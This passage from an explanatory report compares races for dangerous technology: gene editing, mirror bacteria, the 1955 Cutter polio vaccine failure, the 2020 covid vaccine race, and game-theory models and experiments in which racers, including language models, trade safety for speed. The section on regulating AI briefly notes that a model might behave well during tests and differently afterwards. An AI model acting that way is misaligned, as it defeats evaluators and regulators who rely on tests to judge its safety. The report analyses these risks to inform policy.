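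He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, went further in concealing his work. In November 2018 he announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited, hoping to protect the girls against HIV. A Chinese court later found that his team had forged an ethics approval and sentenced him to three years in prison. Several scientists in other countries had known something of his plans but had not made them public, and the outside world learned of the experiment too late to stop it. Neither Cline nor He endangered the general public, but both exposed other scientists to the kind of backlash that can set back a whole field.

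### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists urged researchers not to build mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. The proteins and DNA of every known organism are built from molecules that twist in particular directions, and a mirror bacterium would reverse them all. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards such cells, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to eat them. If so, the bacteria could spread through people, animals and plants. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and the group thought the capability was at least ten years away. It saw no need to restrict work on simpler mirror molecules.

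Agreement is easier at this stage than during a race like the one for insulin. No laboratory has a lead to protect, no company is close to selling a product, and most of the foreseeable benefits come from mirror molecules, which would remain allowed. Researchers met in Paris in June 2025 to discuss where to set the limit. A footnote in the American policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms among the harmful outcomes that can put an experiment under the ban, which Wain-Hobson sees as consistent with what many of the signatories wanted. But the footnote restricts only federal funding, and the policy generally does not restrict purely computational design.

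The main risk of drawing a line so early is that it may block useful work that nobody has foreseen. Cook-Deegan gives an example from human genetics. Several countries banned inherited genetic changes in the 1980s and 1990s, when nobody could make them safely. In 1995 researchers proposed preventing an inherited disease by moving the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg, a change that later generations could inherit. The German ban would probably have made this a crime, although the usual objections to altering human genes hardly applied. American reviewers had said only that they would not consider proposals for inherited changes "at present", so they could change their position without new legislation. The call on mirror bacteria is similarly conditional, and the government must review the 2026 policy at least every four years.

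### Whether the limits slowed dangerous work

Scientists have paused risky research when asked. They observed the 1974 pause although it had no legal force, flu researchers paused their work for a year in 2012, and 11 projects received no exemption from the 2014 pause. The best explanation for the success of the 1974 pause is that biologists at first feared the hazard, and later feared that a breach would turn the public and Congress against the whole field. Each laboratory therefore had a reason to comply even when it could gain from cheating. The UCSF breach shows that this reason was not always enough when a laboratory was close to success.

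The hazard feared in the 1970s turned out to be slight, so the rules had little disaster to prevent. But they gave researchers time to test the danger while work continued under strict containment, and NIH could then relax them based on the evidence. This is much harder with gain-of-function research, because no safe experiment can show how readily an altered virus spreads among people. Supporters and opponents of the work can therefore disagree for years without data that would settle the question.

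There is good evidence that harmless work also lost time. NIH held back pBR322 for about seven months, and it suspended a Harvard scientist's recombinant DNA grants for five months over missing paperwork, although his laboratory had followed the safety rules. The American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. Infectious disease specialists made a similar case in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). This argument is strongest for projects that only might be dangerous, since these have stopped without a review. For the most dangerous experiments, its supporters would need to show that the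 knowledge gained is worth the risk of an escape and that safer methods could not provide it.

Fertility medicine provides the clearest example of research moving elsewhere. For most of the period after 1974, American rules kept federal money out of research on in vitro fertilisation. The work continued in private clinics, and in 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the government had lost its most direct means of influencing it. Pathogen research may be less likely to move into private facilities, because fertility clinics could fund research from patients' fees and virus laboratories have no such income.

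Work could still move to countries with other funders. NIH made 38 percent fewer grants with a foreign component in 2025 and 2026 than in the three years before, by The Economist's count, but most of this drop was unrelated to dangerous pathogens. Ending a grant also ends any influence the funder had through it, though in Wuhan that influence was too weak to obtain the records.

Better data could settle part of the dispute. If publicly and privately funded laboratories reported accidents in the same way, researchers could compare them to see whether oversight makes work safer. Records of how long harmless projects wait for approval would show how much oversight delays research. The new American review body must publish its recommendations every year, so readers will see how often it objects. But its reports will not include experiments that scientists decided not to propose or took to another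 funder.

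## Vaccine approval in 1955 and in the race of 2020

Reviewers of risky biology mostly judge a proposal before anyone has done the experiment. Medicines regulators can require a company to run experiments, and can forbid it to sell its product until they have seen the results. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call this approval regulation, which they define as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before it may take a further step, and uses the results to decide whether to permit that step. Their main example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

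Many other rules require tests but give nobody the power to refuse, or require a licence that a firm can get by paying a fee or filling in a form. Combining tests with a veto makes firms test more, because a regulator usually wants more evidence than a firm would collect for itself. It also gives drug companies a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since they earn most from their newest products and will need its consent again. *A Theory of Approval Regulation* (Carpenter and Ting, 2004) models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does, although both see every test result.

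A company normally tests a new medicine on animals before asking to test it on people. Human trials then have three phases. The last column of the table gives the dates for the covid vaccine made by the American company Moderna.

| Phase | Usual volunteers | What the company must show | Moderna's vaccine in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A few dozen, mostly healthy | The doses tested cause no serious harm | From 16 March, at first 45 people |
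| II | Some hundreds | A suitable dose and early signs of benefit (for a vaccine, an immune response) | From 29 May, 600 people |
| III | Thousands | Benefit compared with a control group, and no serious side effects that outweigh it | From 27 July, about 30,000 people |

American law requires a company to clear FDA review twice, before the first human trial and before sale. Between these reviews the FDA can halt a trial, but the company does not need a new licence for each phase. The FDA can also order more studies after approval, when it has less leverage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

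### The Cutter incident

In the early 1950s polio paralysed thousands of Americans a year, most of them children. Jonas Salk's vaccine consisted of poliovirus inactivated with formaldehyde, and in 1954 a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, tested it on about half a million children. The vaccine's manufacturers were racing against the summer polio season more than against one another. In August 1954, long before the results were known, the foundation ordered up to 27 million doses to keep the manufacturers in production. The government's laboratory began to examine the manufacturers' production records in January 1955.

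On 12 April 1955 the foundation's evaluator announced that the vaccine worked. *‘Injections-While-You-Dance’*, a history of how Britain promoted the vaccine, notes that the American government licensed it within hours. The government gave licences to six companies and had released 13 lots by the next day. The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) attributes this speed to paperwork done in advance.

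But the checks on the commercial vaccine were weaker than those for the trial. Before the trial, three laboratories had tested each lot, and four of the first six lots had failed. For the commercial vaccine, the government's laboratory finished its own cell-culture tests on only about half of the lots and its monkey tests on six. It released most lots based on the makers' records. The trial had also used vaccine from only two companies, Parke Davis and Eli Lilly. Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California, had produced lots that passed the tests, but the foundation did not use them. So although the trial was good evidence for Salk's vaccine, it gave little evidence that Cutter could make it safely.

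On 25 April the Public Health Service heard of a Chicago child who had become paralysed about a week after an injection of Cutter vaccine. By the next evening it knew of five more suspected cases, all in California. On 27 April it asked Cutter to recall the vaccine, and within an hour the company had told all its distributors. Investigators later counted 17 polio cases per 100,000 people injected with Cutter vaccine, compared with fewer than one per 100,000 for the other makers. In 43 of 55 paralysed patients with complete records, paralysis began in the injected limb.

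By October, Nathanson and Hall had counted 204 cases linked to the vaccine, 158 of them paralytic, and 11 deaths (*A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis*, 1955). Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine. The other 125 were relatives or other contacts of vaccinated children. Two production batches, which supplied about 124,000 injections, accounted for 51 of the 79 cases.

Later totals differ slightly. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) gives 164 people severely paralysed and ten dead. Estimates of mild illness are much rougher, because doctors never saw most of it. *The Cutter Incident* (Fitzpatrick, 2006) gives 40,000 cases of polio, while *Companies Courts and Cutter Case*, by the vaccine specialist Offit, gives 70,000 mild cases.

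The rules required vaccine makers to submit records only for the lots they wanted to sell, so the government did not hear about the lots they had discarded. In May 1955, investigators asked for the full production history and learned that the makers had often found live virus after the formaldehyde should have destroyed all of it.

A hypothetical example shows why the discarded lots mattered. Suppose a test catches live virus in 80 percent of the lots that contain it. If 3 percent of a maker's lots contain live virus, about 0.6 percent of the lots that pass will still contain it. If 30 percent do, about 8 percent of the passing lots will. The worse maker discards ten times as many lots, but a reviewer who sees only the records of passing lots cannot tell the two makers apart.

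Offit blames poor filtration, which left cell debris in the vaccine that shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde. *Pandemic Flu, the Cutter Incident and Vaccine Liability*, an opinion article from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, adds that all five companies then making the vaccine had this problem. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the Swedish researcher Sven Gard had already presented evidence that Salk's method did not reliably inactivate the virus, but Salk did not change the method.

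On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended that doctors stop all polio vaccination. Teams of scientists then inspected the factories one by one, and some vaccine was cleared for use again within a week. New requirements at the end of May added tests at two critical points in production, one of them on the filled containers. The government also stationed a scientist at each company's plant and set up a larger regulatory division. These rules slowed supply. Companies released about 1.8 million doses in the six weeks after the change, compared with about 9 million before it.

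One company's failure had stopped its competitors' sales too. It may also have drawn attention away from a smaller problem with vaccine from Wyeth Laboratories. Investigators expected two polio cases among children who had received it but found 11, and Wyeth withdrew the rest of one lot. The Public Health Service published these figures that summer but called them inconclusive. Dhawan and colleagues put the eventual number of Wyeth cases at 37 and write that the report on them stayed confidential.

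In *Gottsdanker v. Cutter Laboratories* (1960), the California District Court of Appeal upheld awards of $139,000 to two children who had caught polio from Cutter's vaccine. The jury had decided that Cutter was not negligent but had sold a product unfit for its purpose. A company that may have to pay damages even when it has taken reasonable care has a strong reason to look for dangers that the official tests miss. But the payment came five years after the injections, which the threat of liability had not prevented.

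### The race for a covid vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and dozens of groups began work on vaccines. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written that spring, cites estimates that a vaccine normally takes more than ten years to develop. Governments wanted one within months to save lives and reopen their economies. The first country to succeed would also gain prestige.

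Russia claimed first place on 11 August, when it registered Sputnik V, a vaccine from the state-run Gamaleya Institute in Moscow. The institute had tested it on 76 volunteers in early-phase trials, and the phase III trial had not begun. China had allowed its army to use one vaccine in June and begun giving others to selected workers in July, also before any phase III results.

President Trump suggested that a vaccine might be ready before the US election on 3 November. At the end of August, the head of the FDA said he would consider authorising a vaccine for emergency use before a phase III trial was complete. On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies, including AstraZeneca, Moderna and Pfizer, publicly pledged not to seek approval until a phase III trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective.

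The companies had good reason to bind themselves. Few patients know enough to compare companies' trial data, so a vaccine that failed after a rushed approval would have damaged confidence in every company's vaccine, as Cutter's had in 1955. Confidence was already falling. In a Pew Research Center survey in September 2020, 51 percent of Americans said they would probably or definitely get a vaccine, down from 72 percent in May. The companies also sold many other medicines and would need the FDA's approval again.

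Coming second was also very valuable, because no company could supply the whole world and governments had ordered from several in advance. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a valuable second place makes it easier for both companies to stay careful. Suppose a careful company has a 20 percent chance of beating a hasty one, and first place is worth 100. The harm that haste does to both must exceed 30 before mutual care is stable if second place is worth nothing, but only 6 if second place is worth 80. The companies then faced a coordination problem, in which each needed reassurance that the others would be careful, and the pledge provided it.

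The pledge required little more of the companies than the FDA probably would have required anyway. Its main effect was to make it harder for politicians to push through an early approval, because the companies had publicly promised not to apply for one. It set no minimum follow-up period and did not bind the Russian and Chinese developers.

The FDA wanted at least half of the volunteers in a phase III trial to have been observed for at least two months after their last dose, since most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The White House held up the guidance containing this requirement, so the FDA put the requirement into a document for its outside advisers and published it on 6 October.

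Pfizer's chief executive had expected to know by the end of October whether the vaccine worked. He now said the company could not apply for authorisation until the third week of November. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced their first phase III result on 9 November and applied on 20 November. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December. The United States authorised it on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. The follow-up rule may therefore have delayed authorisation by about three weeks, while covid was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. Doses were scarce at first, so an earlier start would have protected fewer people than that death rate might suggest.

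### Overlapping the phases

Vaccine development was faster in 2020 mainly because steps normally done in sequence overlapped. Companies usually finish one phase and study the results before paying for the next, because most candidates fail and large trials are expensive. Moderna, with encouraging phase I results, started its phase III trial less than two months after phase II began. Governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Earlier research on related coronaviruses and on the vaccine technology also helped, and infections were so common that the trials quickly recorded enough cases to judge whether the vaccines worked.

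Overlapping the trial stages mainly put money at risk, along with volunteers who joined large trials before the smaller ones had finished. It did not lower the standard of evidence for giving a vaccine to the public. In Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people, 162 of those who received a placebo developed Covid-19, compared with eight of those who received the vaccine. Regulators could also see safety problems during the trials. AstraZeneca paused its trials worldwide in September 2020 after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness, and the American trial did not resume for nearly seven weeks.

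Russia gained little by registering Sputnik V before it had phase III results. Partly because production was slow, Moscow did not open its vaccination clinics until 5 December, three days before Britain began its own programme. Interim results in February 2021 put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6 percent, and early registration had not led to another Cutter incident. But in a Levada Centre poll that month, 62 percent of Russians did not want the vaccine. In April, Brazil's regulator refused to allow imports, citing missing data and doubts about manufacturing quality. The developers rejected these criticisms. Russians had other reasons to distrust their government, so the early registration may explain only part of their reluctance.

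Some ways of speeding up approval do weaken it as a safety check. *Fast Tracking*, a review of rapid vaccine development, describes a proposal to approve vaccines before companies have submitted all the required paperwork. It also cites the polio vaccine as an example of how quickly a vaccine can reach the public. Yet incomplete records kept the government from seeing the danger in 1955, so accepting paperwork after approval is safe only if it could not have changed the decision.

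### Trial results that doctors never saw

By the 2000s the FDA saw far more of the failures than it had in 1955, but doctors who relied on medical journals did not. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the journals with the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Companies that wanted to use these trials in an application had to register them with the agency, along with the planned analyses, so they could not easily hide a failed trial from the FDA or change their measure of success afterwards.

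The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, published 11 in a form that made the result look positive, and published only three as failures. As a result, 94 percent of the published trials looked successful, but the FDA had judged only 51 percent of all the trials positive. The published articles also exaggerated the drugs' average effect by about a third, although each drug still did better than a placebo.

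In a follow-up, Turner and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants and found less distortion. Journals published all 15 positive trials. Of the other 15, seven were published accurately, two were published with results that looked better than they were, and six were not published. The average effect was exaggerated about half as much as before. A 2007 American law that required companies to post many trial results in a public database may have helped, but the study could not separate the law's effect from that of other changes.

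Compliance with that law was poor. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked more than 4,200 trials whose results were due and found that 41 percent had reported on time and 64 percent had reported at all. At that point the government had not fined anyone for missing the deadline.

Independent monitors can catch a misleading claim much sooner. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its covid vaccine had been 79 percent effective in its American trial. The outside board overseeing the trial had seen newer data and complained to the company and to American officials that the figure was out of date. Within days AstraZeneca lowered it to 76 percent. The correction was small, but it came before the FDA had received an application, because the board already had the results.

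### Whether AI could have a similar system

Drug approval has advantages that would be hard to reproduce in other dangerous races. Each drug is a distinct product, so a regulator can approve one and reject another. Trials need hospitals, doctors and volunteers, so they are difficult to run in secret. A drug that proves harmful in a trial normally hurts only the volunteers who took it. Vaccines that contain live virus are a partial exception because they can infect other people. In 1955 relatives of vaccinated people were infected, though only after the vaccine had gone on sale.

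Carpenter and Ezell doubt that advanced AI yet meets these conditions. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but users can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which may change what it can do and make it unclear whether the modified model needs a new approval. Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Nobody may have imagined some of AI's worst harms, and a model might behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

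Another objection is that approval before sale could come too late for AI. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but someone could steal an AI model before its developer releases it. A regulator might therefore have to approve the training of a model or the operation of a large data centre. Carpenter and Ezell also worry about unreported projects and development in countries with weaker rules, since the harm could cross borders.

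Critics of licensing prefer lawsuits, professional duties of care or self-regulation. Carpenter and Ezell reply that approval already coexists with these methods in many industries, so an argument for one method is not necessarily an argument against another. The Cutter case supports them. Liability and approval both applied to the vaccine, and stricter tests fixed a problem that the threat of lawsuits had not prevented.

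They also see reasons why approval might work for AI. Training the most advanced models is so expensive that few companies may be able to afford it, which would make the industry easier to supervise. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think outsiders could detect projects of this size. They point out that Europe once had weaker drug rules than the United States and later tightened them, so competition between countries does not always lower standards. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) suggested that AI rules might be easier to reverse than rules in other fields, which would make them easier to experiment with.

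Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk perhaps the greatest obstacle. They think better tests and experience with lighter rules, such as compulsory reporting, could eventually overcome it. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and American companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. But regulators learned partly from disasters like the Cutter incident, which killed about ten people and could be stopped by recalling the vaccine. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that such gradual learning may fail if the first serious AI accident is hard to recover from.

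## Models and experiments on cutting safety to win

The races over bombs, germs and vaccines differed in so many ways that history alone cannot separate the effects of the number of rivals, the hostility between them, and their knowledge of each other's progress. Game theorists can change one of these conditions at a time. Since 2013, several have built models in which a racer gains speed by giving up safety, and in 2026 researchers published experiments that put people and language models in a similar race.

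### When the winner's safety decides the outcome

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let each team choose any level of safety instead of only "careful" or "fast". Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. After that, only the winner's safety matters. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The payoffs are:

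- 1 for a team that builds a working AI
- 1 − *e* for a team whose rival builds a working AI
- 0 for every team if there is a disaster

The number *e* is the enmity between the teams. It runs from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, which means that a team considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum capability, μ, the more skill counts compared with haste. A weak team can easily overtake a strong one by cutting safety if μ is small, but usually cannot if μ is large.

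The table shows the probability of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

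In the first row, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds a point of risk. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team gives up any safety.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half of it. Weaker teams therefore take greater risks than stronger ones, and the average risk is one in three.

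When both teams know everything, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.5. Its rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2, and would do so because a one-in-five chance of success is better than losing and getting nothing. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where the rival could win only by abandoning safety altogether. The probability of disaster is then 70 percent. The leader can be completely safe only if its lead is 1 or more.

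Teams that know each other's capability are more dangerous here because strong teams take large risks too. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak. But if two strong teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1. As μ grows, close finishes also become rare much more slowly than races in which every team is weak.

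Armstrong and colleagues point out an exception to this result. In the last row of the table, where enmity is moderate and skill matters less, the race is safer if the teams know everyone's capability. Teams that know only their own capability take large safety risks at most capability levels, while a leader that can see it is modestly ahead can take some precautions.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because the winner is less likely to be weak. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects and shared discoveries.

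Bova and colleagues examine another way to reduce enmity: having every developer promise to give away part of any enormous profits, so that losing matters less. If developers valued the chosen causes as highly as their own victory, a pledge of half the profits would halve the effective enmity, lowering the two-team figure from 42 percent to 23 percent. They find that firms would seldom want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities, but acknowledge that a company that had just won the race might be powerful enough to break its promise.

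### Whether rivals should know where they stand

In this model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If one state is ahead by *d* after both have chosen their safety levels, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)). Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73 percent if *m* is 5 and 98 percent if *m* is 20.

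Information about a rival can now help or harm. The states compete less if it reveals a wide gap, but both may cut safety to get ahead if it reveals a near tie. A near tie is less dangerous when luck plays a large part, because giving up a little safety barely changes who wins. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information until *m* reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. An earlier version of the work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as a correction to Armstrong and colleagues, whose warning about information holds only when small leads decide the race.

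In the new model, complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information, but no government can arrange it because states usually know something about their own abilities.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940 estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government was spending heavily and moving ahead despite the safety worries. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have increased secrecy and haste anyway.

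The other historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues are weaker evidence. Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up quickly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The researchers argue that credible information might have prevented the build-up. But much of the build-up produced more of an existing weapon, and they distinguish that from a race for a new technology. The American response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, is a better example of a near tie speeding up a race. Eisenhower gave priority to a delayed satellite project, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

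A regulator that publishes which developers have passed which stage gives rivals this kind of information. While progress is still unpredictable, the list should calm the race, because developers far behind will see that cutting safety is unlikely to help. Close to the finish, two developers at the same stage would learn that they are almost level, and each would have a reason to cut whatever the reviewer does not check. The regulator could not avoid this by publishing only the wide gaps, since rivals would infer a near tie when it published nothing. It could publish in broad bands, or publish the safety evidence without the capability results.

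The regulator can also refuse permission to any team whose safety is below a set level. Neither model includes this power, so teams in the models may choose any level of safety. If the minimum applies to every team, a near tie cannot push safety below it, and publishing does less harm. This protection depends on the quality of the tests, as the Cutter incident showed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, since the eventual loser of a real race may cause a disaster during its own tests. When the loser's safety counts for more, both states choose less safety, because caution puts only the cautious state at a disadvantage but benefits both. Common rules are therefore most useful when every racer's tests are dangerous, not just the winner's final product.

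### More competitors and more resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a matter of luck. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of that total on speed, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

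In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they also keep racing even though each expects a net loss if it wins. Suppose, for example, that the AI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every firm 400, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whoever wins. The winner then expects 70 minus 120, a loss of 50. But a firm that stays out while another firm races expects to lose 120, so it prefers to race as long as someone else will. The researchers suggest, in an account of the research from UChicago Harris (2026), that this may explain why some AI company leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in development.

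*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and concludes that a shared catastrophe will not deter racers, however large it is. But that holds only if each racer's own haste barely changes the danger. In the simple game with two developers, each fast developer added its own risk, so a large enough harm made care the better choice. One firm among dozens may reasonably think its withdrawal would change nothing, but one of two or three leading firms has much less reason to think so.

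In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number of firms, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to make a catastrophe less likely, while above it the extra resources make one more likely. A limit on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in an industry with only a few firms. Nobody has measured the critical number for the AI industry, so we cannot tell from the model whether such a limit would help today.

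One firm can also make the race safer by itself if it convinces its rivals that it will go slowly, because they then slow down too. An approval rule could make such a promise believable, since a regulator can hold the firm to it. The researchers think a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed could have a similar effect, because it would give private firms a more cautious rival.

### Waiting to learn

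Unlike these models, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets a racer wait until it understands the technology better, and makes waiting the central choice. Two states start with limited knowledge, and each has some chance of learning more in each period. A state can wait, or it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. If it has learned enough, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without danger.

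Making the technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is a step ahead, and each has a one-in-four chance of advancing in each period. If each deployment of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster, both states can be content to wait. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy at once. Reducing the risk per deployment from 21 to 16 percent therefore raises the probability that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 17 percent. Once both states are deploying, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

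A small safety improvement may persuade developers to release something they would otherwise have held back. Under staged approval, a reviewer should therefore compare approving a new version with what developers would do if permission were refused, and should not approve it merely because it is safer than the previous one.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When the states are very hostile, a laggard with a reasonable chance of winning with what it already knows will gamble, and the danger falls if it catches up. A laggard that is less hostile or too weak to win by gambling will wait.

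This seems to conflict with the finding that near ties are dangerous, but the two models differ in whether waiting can help. Emery-Xu and colleagues model a single contest, so a state that is almost level gains nothing by waiting. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, it can wait, learn more and still win safely. A hostile developer that a regulator lists one stage behind may therefore be more dangerous than one level with the leader, and helping it catch up could make everyone safer.

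### People in a simulated race

Until recently there was little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to play rival technology companies. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player's company one step forward. Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more in every round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The company in front won 100 units, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

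The data did not support the main predictions, which the researchers had registered in advance. People chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, chose Unsafe somewhat more often.

The maximum risk may have mattered so little because the scoring gave players much to gain from being slightly less safe than their rival. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. Even with a 90 percent maximum, that move carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, and it raises the expected payoff from 59 units to about 99.

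A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the effect of race position disappeared or reversed. The researchers looked for all of these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect.

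The experiment also left out the main feature of a safety-critical race, that one competitor's accident can harm the others. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it affected only that player. A shared hazard could make people more careful, out of concern for others or because a rival's restraint would now protect them too. It could also make them more reckless, because their own caution would no longer be enough to keep them safe. The experiment shows how readily people match a competitor's risk-taking, but not how they would behave if one player's mistake could ruin everyone.

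### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game, again with private risk. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. The table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
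| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices depended little on the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

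Instructions also had large effects. Telling a model to play a risk-taking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that uses such a model to plan its strategy could therefore cause the model to choose Unsafe options far more often by adding a sentence or two to its instructions, perhaps without meaning to.

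Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using two of the language models. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither showed the steady rise that most theoretical models of competition would predict. But adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so this is not a clean test of that prediction.

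It is also unclear whether the systems understood the game. The researchers tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the main comparison, which may have understood the race much better.

### Known and uncertain danger lines

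Research on climate cooperation offers better evidence on shared danger. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into 50 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few, every member lost €15.

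In ten groups the students knew that the danger line was 150 chips. In the other 40 they knew only the range in which it lay, and a computerised wheel picked the exact number after they had chosen. Before contributing, the students announced how much they planned to give, but these announcements were not binding.

| Danger line | Result in ten groups | Students who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
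| 150 | Eight avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it | 18% |

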